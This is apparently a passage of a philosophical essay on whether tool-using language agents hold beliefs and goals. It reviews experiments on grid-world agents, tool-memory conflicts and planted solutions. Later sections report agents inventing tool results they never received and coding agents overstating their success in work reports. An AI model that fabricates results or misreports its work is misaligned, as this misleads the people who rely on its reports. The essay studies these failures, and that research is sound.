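For the desire standard, suppose the function belongs to a hotel's booking program, which wrongly accepts 29 February 2100 and 31 April of any year. The agent has found the line that causes each fault, but the scaffold allows enough tool calls to repair only one. In half of the sessions, the agent receives a message before it chooses, saying that the hotel will never take bookings more than two years ahead. In the other half, the message says that the hotel will close every April and refuse bookings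 for that month.

Each message makes one of the repairs pointless, at least for the next seventy years, and acts as the control for the other. Neither mentions a line of code or tells the agent what to do. If the message were "don't bother with the leap-year test", obeying it would show only that the agent follows instructions. Here the agent has to combine a fact about the hotel with what it knows about the two lines, as the rats had to combine the illness with what they knew about the lever.

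A successful agent might repair the century rule in 30 of 200 sessions after the message about advance bookings, and in 168 of 200 after the message about April. The agent would fail if the counts were 104 and 109, because the outcome's value would not be affecting what it does. It would also fail if either message made it stop working altogether, since it would then be reacting to discouraging news in general.

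Rats don't learn about value as easily as the date agent, which needs only a sentence about the hotel. In later experiments by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson, rats often had to taste the food again after the illness before they worked less for it. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in an abstract on PhilPeople, describes Balleine and Dickinson's research as particularly good evidence that rats have conscious feelings. Passing the test would show that an outcome's value controls the date agent's choice, but not that the agent feels anything about the outcome.

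An agent could also do one thing for a goal and another out of habit. Training on thousands of coding tasks may leave it running the full set of tests after every change, even when the results can't matter, much as the well-practised rats kept pressing. On an action-based account, the agent's choice of repair, but not its routine test runs, would then be evidence of what it believes and wants.

### Passing by imitation

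A language model is trained on many stories about people who stop working on a test once they discover it is rigged. *Language Models as Agent Models (2022)* treats predicting text as inferring and applying the intentions of whoever is communicating, which amounts to simulating an agent. So perhaps the date agent stops editing because a programmer in such a story would stop, rather than because of its own edits and their outcomes.

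A tester can separate the two explanations by making the story and the link disagree. In half of the sessions, she could add the comment "this check seems to pass everything" to the log, whether or not it is true. An agent might reasonably give this testimony some weight, but twenty practice results ought to outweigh it. If removing the link lowers the rate of editing by 60 percentage points and adding the comment lowers it by 5, the agent is following the results. If the two effects are reversed, it is following the story.

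She could also borrow Hershberger's reversal and have the check pass only functions that the agent has made worse. Few people have written about debugging under such a rule, so a model that copied the usual account of debugging would behave like the chicks. Or she could give the tools meaningless names and shuffle their effects at the start of every session, so that no existing text predicts which tool does what.

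Suppose the agent is imitating a person who adapts to whatever links she finds between actions and outcomes. If nobody has described those links, the model still has to work out from the results what will bring about the outcome, and then do it. On Stalnaker's definition it then has the disposition, even though it acquired it by predicting text. Butlin disagrees, because he thinks two systems with the same dispositions can differ in whether they act at all.

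### Sensitivity to instrumental value

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects to a theory of Dretske's on which a bird that learns to peck at red pellets believes that red pellets are in front of it, because its visual state came to cause pecking by correlating with red pellets. Butlin argues that AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions. It learns to output "panda" because an internal pattern correlates with pandas, but it isn't pursuing a goal.

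On his view, AlexNet lacks any way for one output to help with the next, because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes afterwards. He therefore requires that a system learn to produce outputs selectively, by a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. In such a process, information about how the system's outputs change its later inputs influences the learning, and the learning works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

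His main example is Q-learning, a method with which researchers trained a network to play Atari games. The system keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the new situation, $a'$ the best action there, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Suppose the date agent learned this way, with $\gamma = 0.9$, every estimate starting at 0, and each update covering half of the error. On its first attempt it runs the function, earns nothing, then makes the right repair and earns 1. The estimate for the repair rises to 0.5, while the estimate for the run stays at 0. On the second attempt the run again earns nothing, but it leads to a situation in which the repair is worth 0.5. The error is therefore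 $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the estimate for the run rises to about 0.23. The agent comes to value the run for what it makes possible.

Butlin also accepts a simpler method that averages the total reward following each action. The training loop that Lambert describes gives one reward for a whole attempt, so it seems to meet the condition in much the same way. Freezing the weights afterwards doesn't matter, since Butlin thinks a system still acts if its outputs result from the right kind of learning. A model trained only to predict text doesn't qualify, because its guesses during training never affect which text it sees next.

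Butlin also considers a case in which engineers record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and train a second network to reproduce it. The copy makes the same moves, but its training took no account of what those moves lead to, so he denies that it is an agent. By this reasoning, a coding agent that had learned to use tools only from transcripts of other agents could pass the tests with the rigged check and the hotel and still not be acting. The imitation objection then has more force than most defenders of action-based accounts would allow. It also follows that, to tell whether a system acts, we need to know how its developers trained it.

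Butlin's later paper, *The agency in language agents*, takes up the worry that such systems choose their outputs by querying a language model. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides that compares his paper with *AI Wellbeing*, summarises his verdicts:

- A chatbot with no training beyond text prediction is a borderline case, and the answer depends on how systematically it learns from its input.
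- A chatbot trained on human ratings is an agent, with the reservation that its training rewards single replies and not whole conversations.
- The Smallville agents are agents, because their memories, reflections and stored goals let them learn which actions help.
- Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the lessons in later ones, is clearly an agent.

The slides also give a different condition from the 2022 paper. Under it, it is enough for a system to modify itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to achieve them over several steps. The history that counts towards agency can then include the run-time loop as well as training. An agent that tries to repair a function, sees the check fail and tries something else is modifying itself a little in this way within one session.

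### Goals from somewhere else

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach the opposite verdict on language models. They write in the enactive tradition, which takes living things as the model for minds, and set conditions on autonomous agency:

- Individuality requires an agent to be the product of its own activity, and a language model isn't even directly affected by what it does.
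- Normativity requires it to generate its own norms or goals.
- Interactional asymmetry requires it to be the origin and continuing source of its dealings with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros think language models fail this one only in part.

They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks. It can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having one itself.

Tools weaken some of these objections. After one user message, an agent may make two hundred tool calls without further prompting, which comes close to being a continuing source of interaction. The objection about individuality holds for the weights during a session, but less so for a system that writes notes and reads them the next day. The condition about goals is the hardest to meet. In the hotel test, the user sets the task and another message changes what is worth doing, so an agent could respond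 perfectly to both without producing a goal of its own.

Belief may not require goals that originate in the agent. Stalnaker's definition mentions desires without specifying their source, and people get many of their desires from others, such as parents and advertisers. A temp who checks dates for a hotel has beliefs about those dates even if she doesn't care about the hotel. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that she also has goals of her own, such as earning her wages, and that a system with only other people's goals would be a different sort of thing. That is a fair reason to deny that the date agent is autonomous, but a weaker reason to deny that it believes the function is faulty, since its edits depend on the fault in the same way whoever set the goal.

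### Radioman

Butlin grants that many language agents have goals, and that some represent them explicitly, which most animals probably don't. But he doubts that these goals are desires. According to Sorbonne Université's slides, he relies on the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that, together with his beliefs, causes him to turn on every radio he comes across. Radioman sees nothing good about radios being on, and the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. He doesn't seem to have any reason to turn on radios, so a state that combines with beliefs to produce action may still not be a desire.

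Butlin adds two conditions. First, the process that selects actions must have the job of finding ones that serve the agent's objectives. It is an open question whether a network trained to predict the next token has acquired that job, and the hotel test is directly relevant to that question. Second, the agent's desires must come from processes that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads somebody to give up one of two conflicting ambitions. The Smallville agents fail this second condition because their designers fixed their goals, and the agents' reflections revise only their memories.

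The slides raise the question of whether he chose the second condition to get the answer he wanted. The condition has some independent support. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to give them capacities for consistency and unity of purpose, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. Perrier and Bennett also object to designing and using language model agents on the presumption that the agents can sustain coherent goals.

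Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree. *AI Wellbeing* describes the Smallville agents as full planners, and *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* says that such agents have desires and revise their plans to pursue them. The slides report their answer to a problem close to Radioman's, that of the addict whose craving doesn't seem to be a real attraction. They reply that a language agent's goals are not mere compulsions, because they belong to its reasoning about how to achieve broader objectives. This works well for intermediate goals. The agent that planned the Valentine's Day party invited people because it had a party to plan. The reply works less well for the party itself, which served no broader objective and was the agent's goal because a designer had typed it in, though people also have some goals for which they can give no further reason.

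### Whether belief survives without desire

Radioman lacks a proper desire, but he still has beliefs. He turns a knob because he believes that the radio is off and that the knob will turn it on, and the example depends on his having those beliefs. So even if Butlin is right that the date agent's goals aren't desires, the agent can still believe that the function is faulty. Stalnaker's definition only needs "goals" in place of "desires".

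A system without any goals is in a worse position, because no disposition to act serves it better if the function is faulty than if it is sound. The definition then gives no reason to credit it with one belief rather than another, so it is sensible to conclude that it has none. If Butlin's 2022 verdict is right, action-based accounts imply the same about a model trained only to predict text.

Goals can also be thin. *Desire homuncularism* compares the goals of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to those of a traditional thermostat, and suggests that language models may be similar. It describes such systems with Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have elaborate models of the world but hardly want anything. On an action-based account, thin goals limit what an agent's beliefs can be about. If the date agent works only to make the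 function pass, it can believe only that the function will pass. The same limit applies to the states that weak tests select in training. An agent that works to keep impossible bookings out of the hotel can also believe that the function is correct.

Dung adopts a definition by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak that offers a way to check for belief without first settling what desire is. They define beliefs as informational states that are largely separate from motivational ones and can combine with different motivations. A tester could let the agent find the fault, then ask it to warn the hotel's staff instead of repairing the function, or to choose a date that would break a competitor's calendar. If the agent uses the fact about 29 February 2100 for each new task without running the function again, the information isn't tied to one routine. If it can use the fact only to repair the line, it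 is closer to the chicks, however good the repair.

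## Checking the verdict against experiments on agents

Anyone who says that tools gave the date agent a belief assumes that what the agent does after running the function depends on what the function returned. If the agent would have written the same report and made the same edit after `False` as after `True`, the run-time loop exists but the agent ignores it, and the loop can't support a verdict about belief. A tester could measure the dependence by stopping many sessions just before the result arrives, giving half of them `True` and half `False`, and comparing what follows:

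$$D = P(\text{reports a fault} \mid \texttt{True}) - P(\text{reports a fault} \mid \texttt{False}).$$

If 96% of sessions report a fault after `True` and 4% do after `False`, $D$ is 0.92. If the figures are 60% and 58%, the agent had mostly settled the question before the result came. Even then, the network's state would carry information about the function, because different tokens always produce different activations. But it would be hard to call that state a belief if it did not affect anything the agent later wrote or did.

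### A model in a nine-by-nine grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate what a model has worked out about its situation from how it acts. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a 9×9 grid with walls, drawn in text characters, in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model reasoned in writing and then moved left, right, up or down. It called no tools, but this is still a run-time loop, because each move changed the grid and the scaffold put the changed grid into the next input. The model made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

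To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations where it was on the grid, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. Together the probes gave a probability for every possible state of the grid. To infer what the model wanted, the researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to its choices. This method looks for the values that would make a set of choices sensible. It gave each state $s$ a value $g(s)$, chosen so that the model would tend to move into neighbouring states with higher values.

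Let $q(s)$ be the estimated probability of state $s$, $T(s,a)$ the state that move $a$ leads to, and $a$ the move the model made. The belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a')) \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a)).$$

The gap is the expected value that the model gave up by making this move instead of the one that its estimated beliefs and values favoured. In an example with invented figures from Okcu and colleagues, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.48. The expected value could have been 5.34 if the model had exact information about its position, but the additional loss of 1.39 comes from lacking that information, which is a different failing. Calculating the gap comes close to turning Stalnaker's definition of belief into a measurement.

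The researchers took every measurement twice, first by forcing the model to choose a move as soon as it had read the grid, and then by letting it reason and move as it normally would.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Expected gain from knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Position decoded exactly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
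| Key correctly decoded as held or not | 100.0% | 89.5% |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to what its estimated beliefs recommended, but the probes became worse at telling where it was. A random guess among the 39 open cells would be right 2.6% of the time. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from a more precise representation of the grid. The probes may have lost precision partly because of which tokens the researchers read. Before reasoning, they read the last three tokens of the prompt. Afterwards, they read the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the network may represent the chosen move rather than the map.

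Some of the fall in the gap could also come from the inferred values fitting better after reasoning. The researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. On states held back from fitting, the values predicted 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, where a random guess among four directions would get 25%. If the values describe the model's preferences badly, that error accounts for some of the gap. The gap did shrink in every subset of decisions the researchers checked, falling from 0.514 to 0.288 when all the probes were right.

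Three decisions show the problem more directly. In each, the model moved into a blocked cell, but when the researchers asked about the same grid in a separate query, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. These cases were picked because they were failures, so they can't show how common this is. The question may also have made the model process a wall that played no part in its original choice. People do something similar when they pull at a door they know is locked, and we don't conclude that they had no belief about the door unless they do it every time.

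### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then intervened on the model's reasoning. They paired the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had moved differently. The model gave 60% to 67% of the probability to the move that went with the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid. In another test, they added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched in every case where it had given its eventual move less than 70% probability, and in 62.5% of cases where it had given that move at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time.

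The correct grid was in the input throughout, so the model's own written reasoning outweighed what it could have read off the grid. Usually this does no harm, because the model writes its reasoning after reading the grid, so the reasoning passes on what the grid contained. But it suggests that if the date agent has already written "the function looks correct" several times, those sentences may outweigh a single `True`.

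Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers chose twelve consecutive reasoning tokens from which a probe could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations over those twelve tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

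A state can be easy to read from a network's activations and yet hard to use for steering the network. A thermostat's casing warms and cools with the room, so an engineer could read the temperature off it, but the casing does nothing to switch the boiler on. Similarly, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that any later step in the network uses it, which is why Li and colleagues also edited Othello-GPT's activations. A failed edit isn't conclusive either, because the network may hold the same information in several places or the researchers may have edited the wrong layer. Okcu and colleagues limit their negative result to the edits they tried.

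The study tested one fairly small model on one grid with completely predictable moves. Each input contained only the current grid and whether the model held the key, so the model had no memory of earlier steps. The experiment can therefore show how well the model uses its current input, but not whether it retains what it found out earlier, as the date agent must between the run and the repair.

### When a tool contradicts what the model learned

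A model may have learned something false in training and then get a tool result that contradicts it. To find such cases, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, asked models questions without tools and kept the ones that a model answered confidently but wrongly. They then gave those questions to agents that could search the web and run code. An agent that only repeated what its model had learned would therefore get nearly all of them wrong.

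Many agents didn't just repeat the trained answer. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 55.2% of these questions correctly. OpenHands, another agent scaffold, answered 29.4% correctly with GPT-5. On GAIA, a more general set of tasks, Claude Code scored 81.8% and OpenHands 51.0%, though Claude Code's score is based on so few questions that its true rate could be about 20 points lower. This is good evidence that something in the run can displace a trained answer, but not quite proof that tool results did it, since longer reasoning might also have corrected some of the mistakes.

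In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the correct answer were most common in the first tenth of the run, so the agent often had it early but gave a different answer. Claude Code recognised conflicts best, scoring 90.0% on BrowseComp by a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But agents often left the conflicts out of their final answers. On MoNaCo, another benchmark, GPT-5 admitted any uncertainty in only 1.6% of its wrong answers, and Claude Code in 13.9%. When the researchers added a clause asking agents to name unresolved conflicts, both figures rose to about 61%, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

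An agent that recognises a conflict during a run but leaves it out of its answer fails to report what it found, and may also fail to let it affect the conclusion, though it isn't ignoring its tools altogether. A language model judged which runs contained a recognised conflict. Three people who labelled a sample of the same material agreed with one another only 76% of the time, so it isn't always clear which runs belong in this category.

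Sticking with a trained answer can also be the sensible choice. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven older models each question twice, once using only what they had learned and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers disagreed on 14.1% of questions, while those from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 disagreed on 83.2%. For this small model, memory was right and the tool-based answer wrong on 38.1% of all questions, while the reverse was true on only 1.2%. It used its tools so badly that it would have done better answering from memory. Similar trouble arises with passages placed in the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models perform worse whenever a passage contradicts what they have learned, except in tasks that require no knowledge.

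Agents can also give up a correct conclusion. In a scenario from *KC-Bench* (2026), a database returned two phone numbers, one marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, worked out that the marked number had expired, but passed it on to the next system after a simulated user insisted on it. *KC-Bench* describes this as revising a correct belief, but the models may only have complied. An assistant who dials a dead number because her boss insists may still think it is dead. A tester could check by having someone else ask the agent later in the session which number works.

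An agent can also depend too much on its tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) examines agents that adopt corrupted results from searches, code execution and other agents, and whether they mention a conflict but adopt the bad result anyway. A large $D$ is therefore a good sign only if the agent also relies less on a tool it has reason to distrust.

### Evidence in plain view

The date agent asked for its result, so it was looking for an answer when `True` arrived. Agents also come across useful information they didn't ask for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they left a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. Agents came across it in about 80% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a set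 of everyday tasks such as managing messages and calendars, the help text listed a command that would return the full solution. gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of attempts and used the command in 0.5%.

To check whether agents thought the file was a trap or that using it would be cheating, a language model read the reasoning from runs in which an agent had seen a solution and left it alone. It found no case of suspicion and few in which an agent preferred to do its own work, at most 4.9% for any model and benchmark. In most of these runs, the agent's reasoning either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it only in passing. This check could miss reasons that the agents didn't write down. In the grid study, the model's preferred move almost always settled hundreds of tokens before the model stated its choice.

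Other controls are more convincing. The agents could use the solutions, since gpt-oss-120b completed 76% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when the researchers put the solution in the request, compared with 45% without it. Renaming the file made almost no difference, even when the new name identified it as the solution to this specific task. Prompting the agent to reflect when it first came across the file raised the rate at which it opened or ran the file from 37% to 53%.

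In these runs the network processed the text in the transcript, but the agent's later steps were much as they would have been without it. So even if the session is the believer, we can't assume it believes everything in its transcript. The results also fit poorly with the idea that more tools mean more contact with the world. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, giving gpt-oss-120b a file editor as well as a command line raised its success rate from 46.9% to 50.9% but lowered the share of runs in which it used the planted solution from 17.4% to 11.3%.

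Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. In the example runs that models train on, tool results nearly always fit the plan the agent is already following, so a model learns to fetch what it expects and has little reason to learn to notice anything else. This fits the function-based point that training selects a state for tracking something only if tracking it earns reward. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and three attempts to train the habit of noticing, including one that removed and restored files partway through a run, didn't make agents use the solutions more often.

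More computation and newer models help in some settings. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used them in 49.9% of runs there, against 35.2% for its predecessor GLM-4.5. But on AppWorld the newer model did worse, at 0.3% against 2.5%. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, so the rates describe only the agents tested.

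### Results that no tool returned

An agent can also report a result that it never got. If the date agent writes "I ran the check and it returned `True`" without running anything, it may be right about what the function would return, but the function did nothing to produce the claim. This is easy to check in ordinary transcripts, because the scaffold records every call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer claims an action or result that could only have come from a tool. Refusals and statements of what the agent intends to do don't count.

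The experiments in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) concern a neighbouring case, in which the agent does call a tool but gets nothing usable back. Agents asserted a value that the tool hadn't returned in 10.17% of cases under a neutral prompt, and in 14.10% under a prompt written like those that companies use in products. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool signalled that it had failed:

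| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Product-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "ok", but with the value withheld for lack of permission | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Marked "ok", but with a corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Marked as an error: the server failed | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Marked as an error: the request timed out | 1.2% | 0.0% |

An error message almost eliminated the invented values, so these agents were responding to their tools. But they responded to the label on a result much more reliably than to whether the result contained anything. A badly built scaffold that labels every response "ok" could therefore turn a fairly dependable agent into one that makes things up. A tester who simulates failures only with clear error messages will also overestimate how dependable the agent is.

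Some false reports start from a real result and exaggerate it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies unfaithful claims that coding agents made about their own work, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated how far the agent had succeeded. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a different place from the one the user was waiting on, and reported "Done". In 56 of the claims, the agent treated a limited check as proof of something wider. The date agent would do this if it ran the function once, on 29 February 2100, and reported that the whole program handled dates correctly.

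This last kind of error doesn't count against belief. People often overgeneralise from one test, and to do so they have to accept the test's result. A value that the agent makes up is stronger evidence against belief, because the agent would have reported the same value whatever the tool had returned. Even then, the agent may have no belief about the function or may be misreporting one, and a tester can't tell which from the report alone.

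### Behaviour across settings

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes alone can't identify beliefs, even though they read the network directly and so seem to avoid the problem of unreliable reports. Their argument starts from four criteria that Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed in 2024 for deciding whether an internal state is a belief, and each can easily be applied to the date agent.

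| Criterion | What it requires | A test on the date agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States of this kind are mostly true where we would expect the system to get things right | Its conclusions match the facts over many functions, some faulty and some sound |
| Coherence | The states fit together | If it concludes that the function accepts 29 February 2100, it expects the same for 2200 |
| Uniformity | The states occur across different subjects | It treats a stock query or a temperature reading in the same way |
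| Use | The states guide what the system does | It repairs the function, or warns somebody about it |

Friedman and Duede's first worry is that a probe that seems to detect what the model takes to be true may instead detect what people commonly say. Researchers train the probe on sentences with labels such as "true" and "false", but the label "widely believed by experts" would fit nearly the same sentences as "true". Tool results offer a good way to separate the two. A tester can use functions whose README claims they are correct but whose output shows that they aren't, and check whether the probe's readings match the README or the output.

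Their main worry is that several different attitudes meet all four criteria. Following Michael Bratman, they distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A barrister may build her case on her client's story without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same when the stakes change, whereas what somebody accepts depends on the stakes. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the stakes and the evidence separately and watch the behaviour.

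With the date agent, the tester could say in one session that the function belongs to a classroom exercise, and in another that a hospital uses it to schedule treatment. The agent's confidence that the function is faulty should stay about the same, but it may reasonably check more often in the hospital case, where a mistake could do more harm. So the tester needs to infer the degree of belief from many decisions with known payoffs, as Smolin and Wilder did, rather than from how often the agent runs the function again.

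Some philosophers think that even human beliefs come in fragments, and that different situations bring out different fragments. If they are right, an agent whose answer shifts between settings may still have beliefs, and the tester has learned which settings bring out which ones. This makes stability a weaker criterion for belief, but changing an answer within one session when nothing relevant has changed still counts against an agent having beliefs.

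Friedman and Duede support studying behaviour first with a case from neuroscience. Some fish navigate by producing an electric field, and biologists had studied them with signals that covered the whole fish. The biologists realised that prey produces narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they used those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Researchers who train probes on sentences like "China is bigger than the Vatican" might similarly miss whatever states a network uses to handle tool results. They need to see what agents do with such results to know where to look.

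Friedman and Duede suggest varying four things: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. They describe work by Geng and colleagues (2025) that varied the last. Models stated a view, for instance on whether to ban single-use plastics, and made a related choice through a tool call, such as picking disposable or reusable utensils. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after they read or discussed relevant material. A "yes now" verdict requires this kind of dependence on what happens during a session, although the material was text that somebody had written, not the output of a program.

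They also want tests to be severe, meaning that a system without the ability being tested would almost certainly fail. Asking the date agent whether 2100 is a leap year isn't severe, because any model could answer from training. The position paper by Wang, Qian and colleagues separates tasks that a given model can reliably complete by its own reasoning from those that require outside information. This division differs from model to model and can't be observed directly, so a tester has to estimate it by first running the model without tools. The severe cases are the ones where the model does no better than guessing.

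Friedman and Duede don't offer these tests as proof that models have beliefs. They largely set that question aside because they think behaviour can tell us when to trust a model whether or not it has a mind. A verdict on belief also requires an account of what belief is, and on some accounts no behavioural result would change the verdict. Searle would deny that an agent could have beliefs solely by running a program, and Butlin's answer depends partly on how developers trained the agent.

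### A checklist

For verdicts that experiments can overturn, the table lists what to vary, what to hold fixed and what result would count against the verdict. With 200 sessions in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two rates is at most 5 percentage points, so differences smaller than about 10 points are weak evidence.

| Vary | Hold fixed | Result that would overturn a verdict |
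|---|---|---|
| What the tool returns: `True`, `False`, an error, or an empty result marked "ok" | The transcript up to that point | "Yes now" fails if reports and edits are much the same whatever comes back |
| Whether the agent has the tool | The model, the task and any pasted code | "Yes now" gives way to "yes already" if the model does as well without the tool, including on facts it couldn't have worked out |
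| How reliable the tool has been so far | The latest result | A claim that the agent weighs evidence fails if it trusts a broken tool as much as a working one |
| A sentence in the agent's reasoning that contradicts the result | The result itself | A claim that the result settled the matter fails if the agent follows the sentence |
| The stakes and the goal | The evidence | "Believes" gives way to "accepts" if its confidence in the fault follows the stakes |
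| The software, the wording and the names of the tools | The kind of fact in question | A verdict on agents in general shrinks to one setting if the effect appears only there |
| The internal state that a probe reads | The input | A claim that this state is the belief weakens if edits at several layers leave behaviour unchanged |
| All of the above, one at a time | Everything else | "Still no" fails, if its ground was that agents ignore their tools, when the agent follows good results and discounts bad ones throughout |
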